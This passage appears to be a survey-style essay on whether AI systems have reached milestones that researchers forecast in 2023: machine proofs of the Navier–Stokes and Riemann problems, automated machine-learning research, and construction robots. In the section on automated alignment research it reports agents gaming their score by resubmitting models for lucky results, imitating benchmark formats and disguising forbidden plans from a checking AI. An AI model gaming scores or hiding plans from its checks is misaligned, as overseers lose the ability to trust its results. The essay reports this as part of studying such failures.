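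Machines can therefore often prove research-level theorems that people have already stated. It is less clear whether they can do so "routinely" at the level of the top journals, because First Proof's referees did not compare the problems with what those journals publish. None of this tests whether a machine can find its own theorems. Nobody has shown that machines meet the condition, though the task may well be feasible already.

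### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

One of the Millennium Prize Problems, the survey's example of long-standing open problems, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to calculate how water and air move. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1 here) with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, which an outside force f may push, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

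The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and the outside push. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray showed that these equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, though the solutions need not be smooth. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly would stay smooth forever, or whether its speed could grow without limit somewhere in the fluid within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

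The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as an answer:

| Version | Setting | Outside force | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | All of space | Smooth force allowed | At least one flow cannot stay smooth |
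| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Smooth force allowed | The same as C |

Versions A and C can both be true, because A is only about a fluid with no external force acting on it. Most mathematicians study that case, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) takes it to be what most people mean by "the Navier-Stokes problem".

### What OpenAI claimed

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of versions C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits it to a large group of AI agents running on an unreleased model. The theorem, which *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates, is that for every viscosity there is a smooth force that can drive a fluid from rest to a blow-up at time t = 1. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time. In symbols, the flow satisfies

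sup ‖u‖_(L²) < ∞ and limsup_(t→1) ‖u‖_(L∞) = ∞

so its energy stays bounded while its greatest speed does not. The question of whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force remains open.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its core shrinks. A simplified, round core shows how the speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite. If the core has radius r and moves at speed v, its energy is proportional to v²r³. When the radius halves and the speed doubles, the energy falls by half, and this can repeat indefinitely.

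Any flow solves the equations if one can choose the force f freely, since f can be set to whatever the other terms leave over. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while f stays smooth. Several terms grow without limit as the vortex shrinks, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

The mathematicians Lei and Ren (2026) explain how the proof works in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. It first builds an approximate flow that looks nearly the same at every scale as it contracts. This leaves two errors. One is harmless because it fades faster than any power of the time left before the blowup. The other does not fade as quickly, so the proof cancels it by adding oscillating pulses to the flow.

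### How well people have checked the proof

OpenAI published a written proof and a formal version in Lean. The written proof is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, produced and verified the formal version in 17 hours.

If the formal version states the problem correctly and passes Lean's check, the theorem is true even if the written proof contains mistakes. But the check does not show that the written proof is right, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues about proofs that AI has translated into Lean. The AI might repair a gap in the original without telling anyone, and a mathematician trying to learn the method from the written proof would then run into that gap.

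Independent checking by people takes longer. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* records that no refereed verification existed four days after the announcement. Specialists started using the proof within weeks, however. Lei and Ren rewrote part of it in a more readable form, claimed no original contribution, and called OpenAI's work "a major advance". *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows that share two features of the new solution when the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. People who rebuild an argument in detail are quite likely to notice if an important piece is missing, although their work is not the same as a referee's report.

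Official bodies described the Navier–Stokes announcement cautiously. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it a milestone and says that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published a day later, says the problem has "apparently been settled".

### How much people contributed

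OpenAI says that people guided its search at several points. They started it on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and set agents to work on all six that remained. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a blow-up. They also included some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction.

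Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations, with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to share each group's best ideas with the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

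The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an outside estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million at retail prices.

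People also supplied the approach. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a carefully shaped force could make a fluid break down, but most of their colleagues ignored this work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, privately developed the idea for about a year with Claude and Codex. In August 2026 they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, Tao wrote on 7 September that the pair had not solved the Millennium problem but were close enough that finishing looked feasible.

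Buckmaster had put drafts of this work into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them, but says he did not get an answer (statement quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two Euler results are different theorems, one with a force and one without, which is some evidence that the agents did not simply copy but does not settle where the first idea came from.

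The survey requires the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Read strictly, that condition rules out the Navier–Stokes run, because people intervened during it. But they mostly reallocated computing power and shared the agents' own findings, which a leading laboratory could surely automate within a year. The survey does not forbid the machine from reading earlier research, and a human prize winner would have read it too.

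Any problem on the survey's list would satisfy the condition, so it also matters less that OpenAI proved a version with an outside force. The Euler result may fit the condition even better, because it has no outside force, it answers a famous question, and OpenAI mentions no intervention during those 50 hours. If either proof is correct, the task is probably feasible about 24 years earlier than researchers predicted in 2023.

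OpenAI's success rate is harder to judge. Its agents began with six Millennium problems and solved one, but the company took most of the agents off the other five after a few days. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Ten weeks later, another of the six problems appeared to have been solved. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

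Bernhard Riemann made this conjecture in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This is really a claim about prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to x, and the hypothesis is true exactly when the error in that estimate grows hardly faster than the square root of x. Many theorems in number theory depend on a more general version, which Alpöge says his method also proves for one important family of functions.

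He published no readable proof, only Lean code. The code is about 17 million lines long, more than all the Lean that Yang-Hui He thought people had written a year earlier, if "millions" is taken to mean fewer than seventeen. Long as it is, checking took a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, expresses "full confidence" in the proof and gives four grounds:

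| What could go wrong | How they checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann Hypothesis | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code does not run | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| A step is invalid, or Lean itself has a fault | Several separate checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

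Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a log of his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), it confirms that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproved assumptions. This is stronger public evidence of correctness than exists for Navier–Stokes, because it leaves little room for an error in translating the statement into Lean.

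Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". He admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude did.

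A collaboration like this does not meet the survey's condition that the machine work alone. It fits the LEAP panel's question far better, because that question allows human help. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, and it seems to have taken about fifteen months. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

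Hardly anyone can yet explain why the proof works. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had circulated a draft explanation within two days, but James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said no human fully understood the argument. The solution made Maynard "super excited", although he thought a proof by AI "slightly unsatisfying", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

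### Why the prizes will take years

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not awarded a prize for either problem by early December 2026, and its rules would not have allowed it to. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) describes the procedure. A solution must first appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a peer-reviewed mathematics journal with a worldwide reputation. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result, before the institute decides whether to examine it in detail. If it does, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to report on the solution.

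The two-year wait starts when such an outlet publishes the proof, not when the proof is announced. If a journal published one of the proofs in mid-2027, the institute could consider it in mid-2029 at the earliest. The wait gives other mathematicians time to find errors and work out who deserves credit. The institute can also recognise earlier work that a solution crucially depends on, or recommend that whoever did that work share the prize, which could matter for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

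Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive a prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, nevertheless defends the slow procedure. It calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and predicts an arduous path from there to rigorous human understanding. It still refers to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled.

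These rules do not affect the survey task, because respondents were asked when a machine could solve such a problem, not when it would win a million dollars. A formal check can establish whether a proof is correct long before the institute decides on the prize, so dating the achievement by the award would place it several years too late.

### Choosing problems and building theories

Some mathematicians argue that solving problems was never the hardest part of their work. Tao considers theory building, in which mathematicians create new concepts and connect them, at least equally important. He writes that mathematicians could ignore the difference in the past, because whoever solved a hard problem usually also invented a technique, trained students in it and made the subject easier to understand. A machine may solve the problem without doing any of these other things.

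He divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and fitting it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly sped up the first two. Its record on explanation is mixed, since it often spends too long on trivial points and too little on the new ideas. He expects the last stage to remain the slowest and the hardest to automate. In August 2026 he warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof fitted that description three months later.

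Yang-Hui He distinguishes finding proofs from finding interesting problems. The Riemann Hypothesis came from the second kind of work, when the first zeros of the zeta function were calculated and examined for a pattern. His Birch Test for machines that find problems has three conditions. People may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm; a human expert must find the resulting statement meaningful; and the statement must matter to other researchers. By November 2025, a few discoveries had come close, but none had passed.

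Devising fruitful definitions is plausibly harder for machines to learn than proving theorems, because the results take longer to judge. A program can check whether a proof is valid in hours, and a laboratory can use millions of these checks to train a model. Mathematicians have no such program for judging whether a new definition is fruitful. They find out by using it, often for decades, which is too slow to help with training.

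But the argument has weak points. Machines already propose conjectures, and one of the near misses on the Birch Test, a number theory pattern called murmurations, has opened a new line of research. A good definition often shortens many later proofs, and a program could measure that. Tao would presumably object that a machine trained to shorten proofs might do so without teaching anyone anything. It is also too early to say that the new proofs contain no theory. The Clay Institute chose its problems because they seemed to require new structures and methods. Either the machines found such methods and people have not yet extracted them from the code, or the problems needed less new theory than people believed. Rubinstein and others who are now reading the Riemann proof should be able to tell which.

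Recent history also gives some reason to distrust claims about what machines can't do in mathematics. Williamson writes that as recently as 2024 he and many others predicted that language models would not give mathematicians useful answers. In early May 2026 he was still preparing slides to persuade his colleagues that the models could sometimes help with research.

A machine would not need to found a new branch of mathematics to complete the survey's theorem task. Top journals publish many papers that extend a known result or settle a question somebody else raised, and a machine could search the literature for such questions. It would have to pick ones that editors care about, repeatedly and without help. This is much easier than the theory building Tao has in mind, and the next few batches of tests like First Proof could measure it if the systems chose the problems themselves.

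## Replicating, researching and writing machine-learning papers

Two of the six late tasks that Grace and colleagues report are part of the respondents' own work: replicating a machine-learning paper, forecast for 2035, and researching and writing a new one from a one-sentence question, forecast for 2042. The machine must do both without help. The replication must meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers test whether published results can be reproduced, and the new paper must be good enough for a leading conference.

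By late 2026, AI agents (language models that can run programs, search the web and keep working for days) could do much of the work for a machine-learning paper, including writing the code and running the experiments. In the most direct test, they were bad at deciding what the experiments showed and whether the results were worth publishing.

### Early systems and replication benchmarks

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, one of the first systems to attempt a whole paper. Its second version needs no human-written template code. It tries many experiments, branches out from the promising ones and writes up the results. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's manuscripts for blind review at an ICLR conference workshop. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. This was a modest success, because workshops accept preliminary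 work that a main conference would reject.

The company Intology reported a bigger success the same year, when ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi for its main proceedings. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that people helped to prepare Zochi's manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees. That help would disqualify the Zochi paper under the survey's rules.

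Replication had clearer tests from the start. CORE-Bench, from 2024, gives an agent the code and data of a published study and checks whether it can reproduce the results. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent has to replicate 20 papers from the ICML conference without the original code. The best agent at the time scored about a fifth of the marks.

Those early scores are out of date. Kirgis and colleagues write that agents running on open-source software now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. The survey's replication task is probably feasible already, about nine years before its forecast date. However, neither benchmark applies the Reproducibility Challenge's standard.

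### What acceptance at a conference proves

If a main conference accepted a paper that a machine wrote without help, this would be limited evidence of the machine's ability, because acceptance depends partly on who judges the paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

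These figures show how much luck a weak paper can have. Let a be the share of papers that each committee accepts. If half of one committee's accepted papers fail with the other, and vice versa, the two disagree on a/2 + a/2 = a of all papers, so a is about 25%. The papers that the first committee rejects and the second accepts are then 12.5% of the total, out of the 75% that the first rejects. A rejected paper therefore has about a one in six chance with a new committee. If a company submitted ten papers of that standard and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance would be

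1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 84%

A machine's rejected papers may well be worse than people's on average, which would lower this figure. But a machine can cheaply write far more than ten papers, and its developer can announce the acceptance without mentioning the failures. Referees are also unlikely to catch subtle mistakes, because they often know little about a paper's specific subject and NeurIPS asks them to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

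The survey's wording, "of a quality that could be accepted", has the same weakness. One lucky paper might satisfy it, though most respondents presumably pictured a system that could write such papers fairly reliably.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on overworked referees. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent could not find the answers online. They then asked researchers who had written the original paper, and had spent months on the same problem, to grade the agent's manuscript as they would a conference submission. This method, which they call a shadow evaluation, comes close to the survey's task, because people supply the question and the machine does the research and writes the paper.

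One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model is used to. In both runs the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working through an open-source program called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and the open web. It could delegate work to other agents, one of which reviewed the finished PDF using the NeurIPS review form. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

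People intervened three times. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of hours of experiments on graphics processors and produced complete manuscripts. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who found the agents' first hypotheses close to their own early ideas. The agents did better than Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

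Both papers failed anyway. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%.

Much of the trouble began on the first day. The agents dropped promising ideas after experiments that were too small to decide anything, often on data they had made up or picked by hand. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

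The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little of interest remained. They gave the most damaging objections no more weight than trivial ones. Neither agent started again with a new approach, though both had time to do so and each finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

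The agents also failed in more basic ways, such as ignoring instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be. Both manuscripts ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own program. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test its chosen idea at scale. It too ended with a negative result and nothing new.

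Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores were so low, and the faults so obvious, that bias is unlikely to explain them. The team has published the reviews, along with the agent's paper and detailed logs for the personas question, so that others can check. It has withheld the paper and detailed logs for the detector question because the original study is not yet public.

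The bigger problem is that the survey asks what a leading laboratory could build within a year, and two general-purpose agents with $3,000 each fall well short of such an effort. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited it on frontier AI research. The results are good evidence that off-the-shelf agents could not do the task in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that the task was infeasible in the survey's sense.

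Newer models are stronger but still have gaps in their research skills. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Ten goals with a score

That same summer, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and hallucination.

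For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and copy one another's code. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and another AI system checked their code for violations.

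The score combines three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark b, it measures how much of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result the new method covers:

c_b = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark with a maximum of 100% gets c = 0.5. The agents then tried to raise the geometric mean over all n benchmarks:

G = (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n)^(1/n)

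Using the geometric mean penalizes methods that do well on only some benchmarks. A method that covers 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. In every case, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models and, for almost every fault, to longer test conversations.

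Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to propose their own methods for seven of the faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour.

Chen and colleagues stress that the comparison is uneven. The people got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. People who could run their ideas, see the results and try again might have done much better.

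In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The audit covers only those faults, so it does not show that the two models are almost equally safe. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they have released their code and benchmarks.

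Kirgis's agents and Chen's agents ran on the same model, so the choice of model can't explain why Kirgis's failed and Chen's succeeded. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) offer a better explanation in *pAI/MSc*, a report on a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. They argue that automated research has worked best where the agent may change only a few things, learns the result within minutes and has a number to improve. Chen's agents quickly received a score they could try to improve, whereas Kirgis's agents had an open question and an environment that gave them no reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer to an answer.

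An agent judged by a numerical score can also cheat to raise it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and others had imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these methods became a reported result. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing similar, and if anything, their agents abandoned exciting claims too readily.

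Many conference papers propose a method and show that it improves a benchmark. A laboratory that wanted to pass the survey's test could choose a benchmark and have agents try hundreds of methods for improving it. The remaining problems would be explaining the result and writing the paper. The task therefore seems closer to being automated than the two rejections suggest.

### The parts of a paper

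The table divides the work on a paper into five parts and gives the state of each in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, with additions from Chen and colleagues and from OpenAI.

| Part | What agents do | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suggest reasonable hypotheses once they have a topic | People still choose the topics and set priorities |
| Experiment | Write the code, run the machines, fix most faults | Samples too small, data chosen for convenience |
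| Interpretation | Withdraw claims that fail a test | Treat a few failed attempts as proof that nothing works |
| Writing | Produce a complete, typeset manuscript | Dense prose, few figures, too many pages |
| Review | Find many of the faults that experts find | Too lenient, and poor at ranking faults by importance |

The parts of producing a paper depend on one another. Kirgis's agents wrote badly partly because they had little to report, and better formatting would not have fixed either paper. Weaknesses in writing are probably the easiest to fix, since a laboratory can tell a program to count pages. Weaknesses in interpretation are harder to fix because no program can check whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it, as a proof checker can check the steps in a mathematical manuscript.

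Mistakes of interpretation are dangerous because people may miss them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research meant to keep AI systems safe consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor machines notice. Anyone could see that the papers in Kirgis's experiments were bad, but a somewhat better agent could be harder to supervise because its mistakes would be less obvious.

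### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves

The laboratories have far more experience with automated research than outsiders do, and they describe faster progress. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

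Senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision. If OpenAI meets that target, the system should be able to do the survey's task 14 years before the forecast date.

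OpenAI's own data shows less independence than the word "intern" suggests. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents needed more guidance as tasks became more complex, so they presumably needed at least as much on tasks lasting several days. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since human interns need direction too, but the survey's task allows no help.

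The data has other limits. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The company also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain the infrastructure.

OpenAI reports that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. These figures measure running time, so a night an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a night that produces something useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly points out that the number shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

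Anthropic rates its research and development on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work while people direct them closely and put the pieces together. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is at that level or above. At the fifth level, Claude "leads" and people supervise only in broad terms. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

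Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings. The boundary between collaborating and leading also depends on what counts as close supervision, and a small change in that judgement could move a lot of work from one level to the other. Agents may lead mostly on routine jobs, so the 26% of work they lead may not account for 26% of the progress.

Neither company's measure has been independently checked. The closest thing to a check is METR's estimate, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that internal AI systems had likely contributed. This supports the general claim that AI speeds up the work, but it does not test the 26% figure, and it too is about well-specified tasks.

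Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that wants governments to require such reporting. In their summary, they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing important decisions to AI. Their detailed account is more careful. It calls decision-making the least advanced part of the process and says that people still set the direction of research and approve the most consequential steps. The second reading fits OpenAI's data better, since high-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. (Plans are short, though, so that fraction would be small in any case.)

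### Whether research taste is a lasting barrier

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the ability to choose questions worth asking and to sense early which results will matter. If machines lack it, the other parts of research can speed up only so far. Suppose people must do a share h of the work at their old speed, and machines do the rest k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

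S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If h is one tenth, S can never exceed 10, however fast the machines become. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions "lack of taste" as one reason a shortage of human labour could hold back AI progress in this way.

The argument for a lasting barrier is similar to the one for new definitions in mathematics, whose value becomes clear too slowly to help with training. Abdelmoneum and colleagues point out that a paper's importance can take years to recognise, and that any quick substitute, such as a reviewer's score, is easy to exploit. In their experience, a single agent asked for ideas tends to settle early on something generic. They got better plans by having three agents with conflicting aims argue, but they still leave judgements of novelty and correctness to people.

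Those who expect the barrier to fall can point to signs that AI's judgement is already improving. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI will be able to automate research projects that last months.

Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. They also used an AI judge to reject proposals that were not original enough. With this filter, the best method for sycophancy scored 64 for novelty instead of 39, and the best one for power-seeking scored 66 instead of 42, both well above the human ideas. In the longer test conversations, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse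 on sycophancy.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Chen's agents chose a direction only after people had chosen the fault, the benchmarks and the scoring formula, and those choices required much of the project's taste. Predicting which of several proposed ideas will work is also easier than coming up with a good one or noticing that the question is badly framed.

Kirgis and colleagues offer a better reason to think that training could improve judgement. Their AI reviewers recognised that the drafts were poor, even though the agents that wrote them could not make them good. If a model judges research better than it does research, a laboratory could use its verdicts as a reward in training, much as it uses correct answers to train models in mathematics. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and training a writer on its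 verdicts would teach the writer nothing about research. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers would be an easy way to test whether they can tell the two apart.

It is also unclear how much taste AI development needs. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much work at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, agents like Chen's could speed up AI development considerably even if they still cannot write a good NeurIPS paper about an open question.

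## Electrical wiring and other physical work

Wiring a new house is the only one of the six late tasks in which a machine has to handle real objects. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do it in 2040. By the end of 2026, robots on commercial building sites could mark out layouts and drill holes for electrical fittings, but there seems to be no public demonstration of a robot running cable through a house and connecting it.

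### The steps of wiring a house

An electrician starts with the plans, which show where the sockets, switches and lights go but often leave the cable routes to whoever does the work. Some robots already work from digital plans. *Robots are solving construction’s challenges, including a workforce shortage* (Cain, 2024) describes one that draws a building's layout on the floor of a commercial project. Choosing cable routes is desk work, and the AI systems of 2026 can probably do much of it, so this step is unlikely to delay a well-funded laboratory.

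The machine then has to get around an unfinished building. *Robotic deployment on construction sites* (2024) describes trials on sites run by the Montreal contractor Pomerleau. On one floor of a hospital, workers occasionally crossed the robot's path in long, narrow corridors, and on another it had to pass through gaps between boilers and pipes. A commercial building at an early stage of construction was littered with materials. The team analysed each site's likely difficulties before sending the robot in, which a machine that gets a one-sentence instruction would have to do itself.

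Automation of the physical steps is most advanced in drilling. *Dual-Arm Construction Robot for Automatic Fixation of Structural Parts to Concrete Surfaces* (2024) describes an earlier robot that drills concrete ceilings using a digital model of the building. Another robot drills the walls of elevator shafts and inserts anchor bolts, but people then attach the brackets. The toolmaker Hilti says its Jaibot marks and drills ceilings autonomously. *Rise of the Machines*, an article in the electrical contractors' magazine EC&M, quotes that claim as an example of marketing copy.

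In brick and concrete houses, electricians also cut slots in the walls for the cables. TU Dresden's *project approval "E-Assist"* (2025) announces research on a mobile robot that would cut these slots automatically. The project was only starting in November 2025, so the university's engineers evidently didn't consider the problem solved.

A robot can drill from a plan because the plan shows where the hole goes and the ceiling stays still. Cable is much harder to handle because it bends and twists whenever something touches it. Jaya, Michalak and colleagues reported in *Industrial Cabling in Constrained Environments* (2024) that people still did most industrial cabling by hand. They built a robot that picks up a plug, inserts it, clips the cable along its route and inserts the plug at the other end. It has custom-made grippers and a passive part that turns the cable the right way round so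 that the robot can grip the plug again. This hardware lets the robot work by moving to set positions, without complex control.

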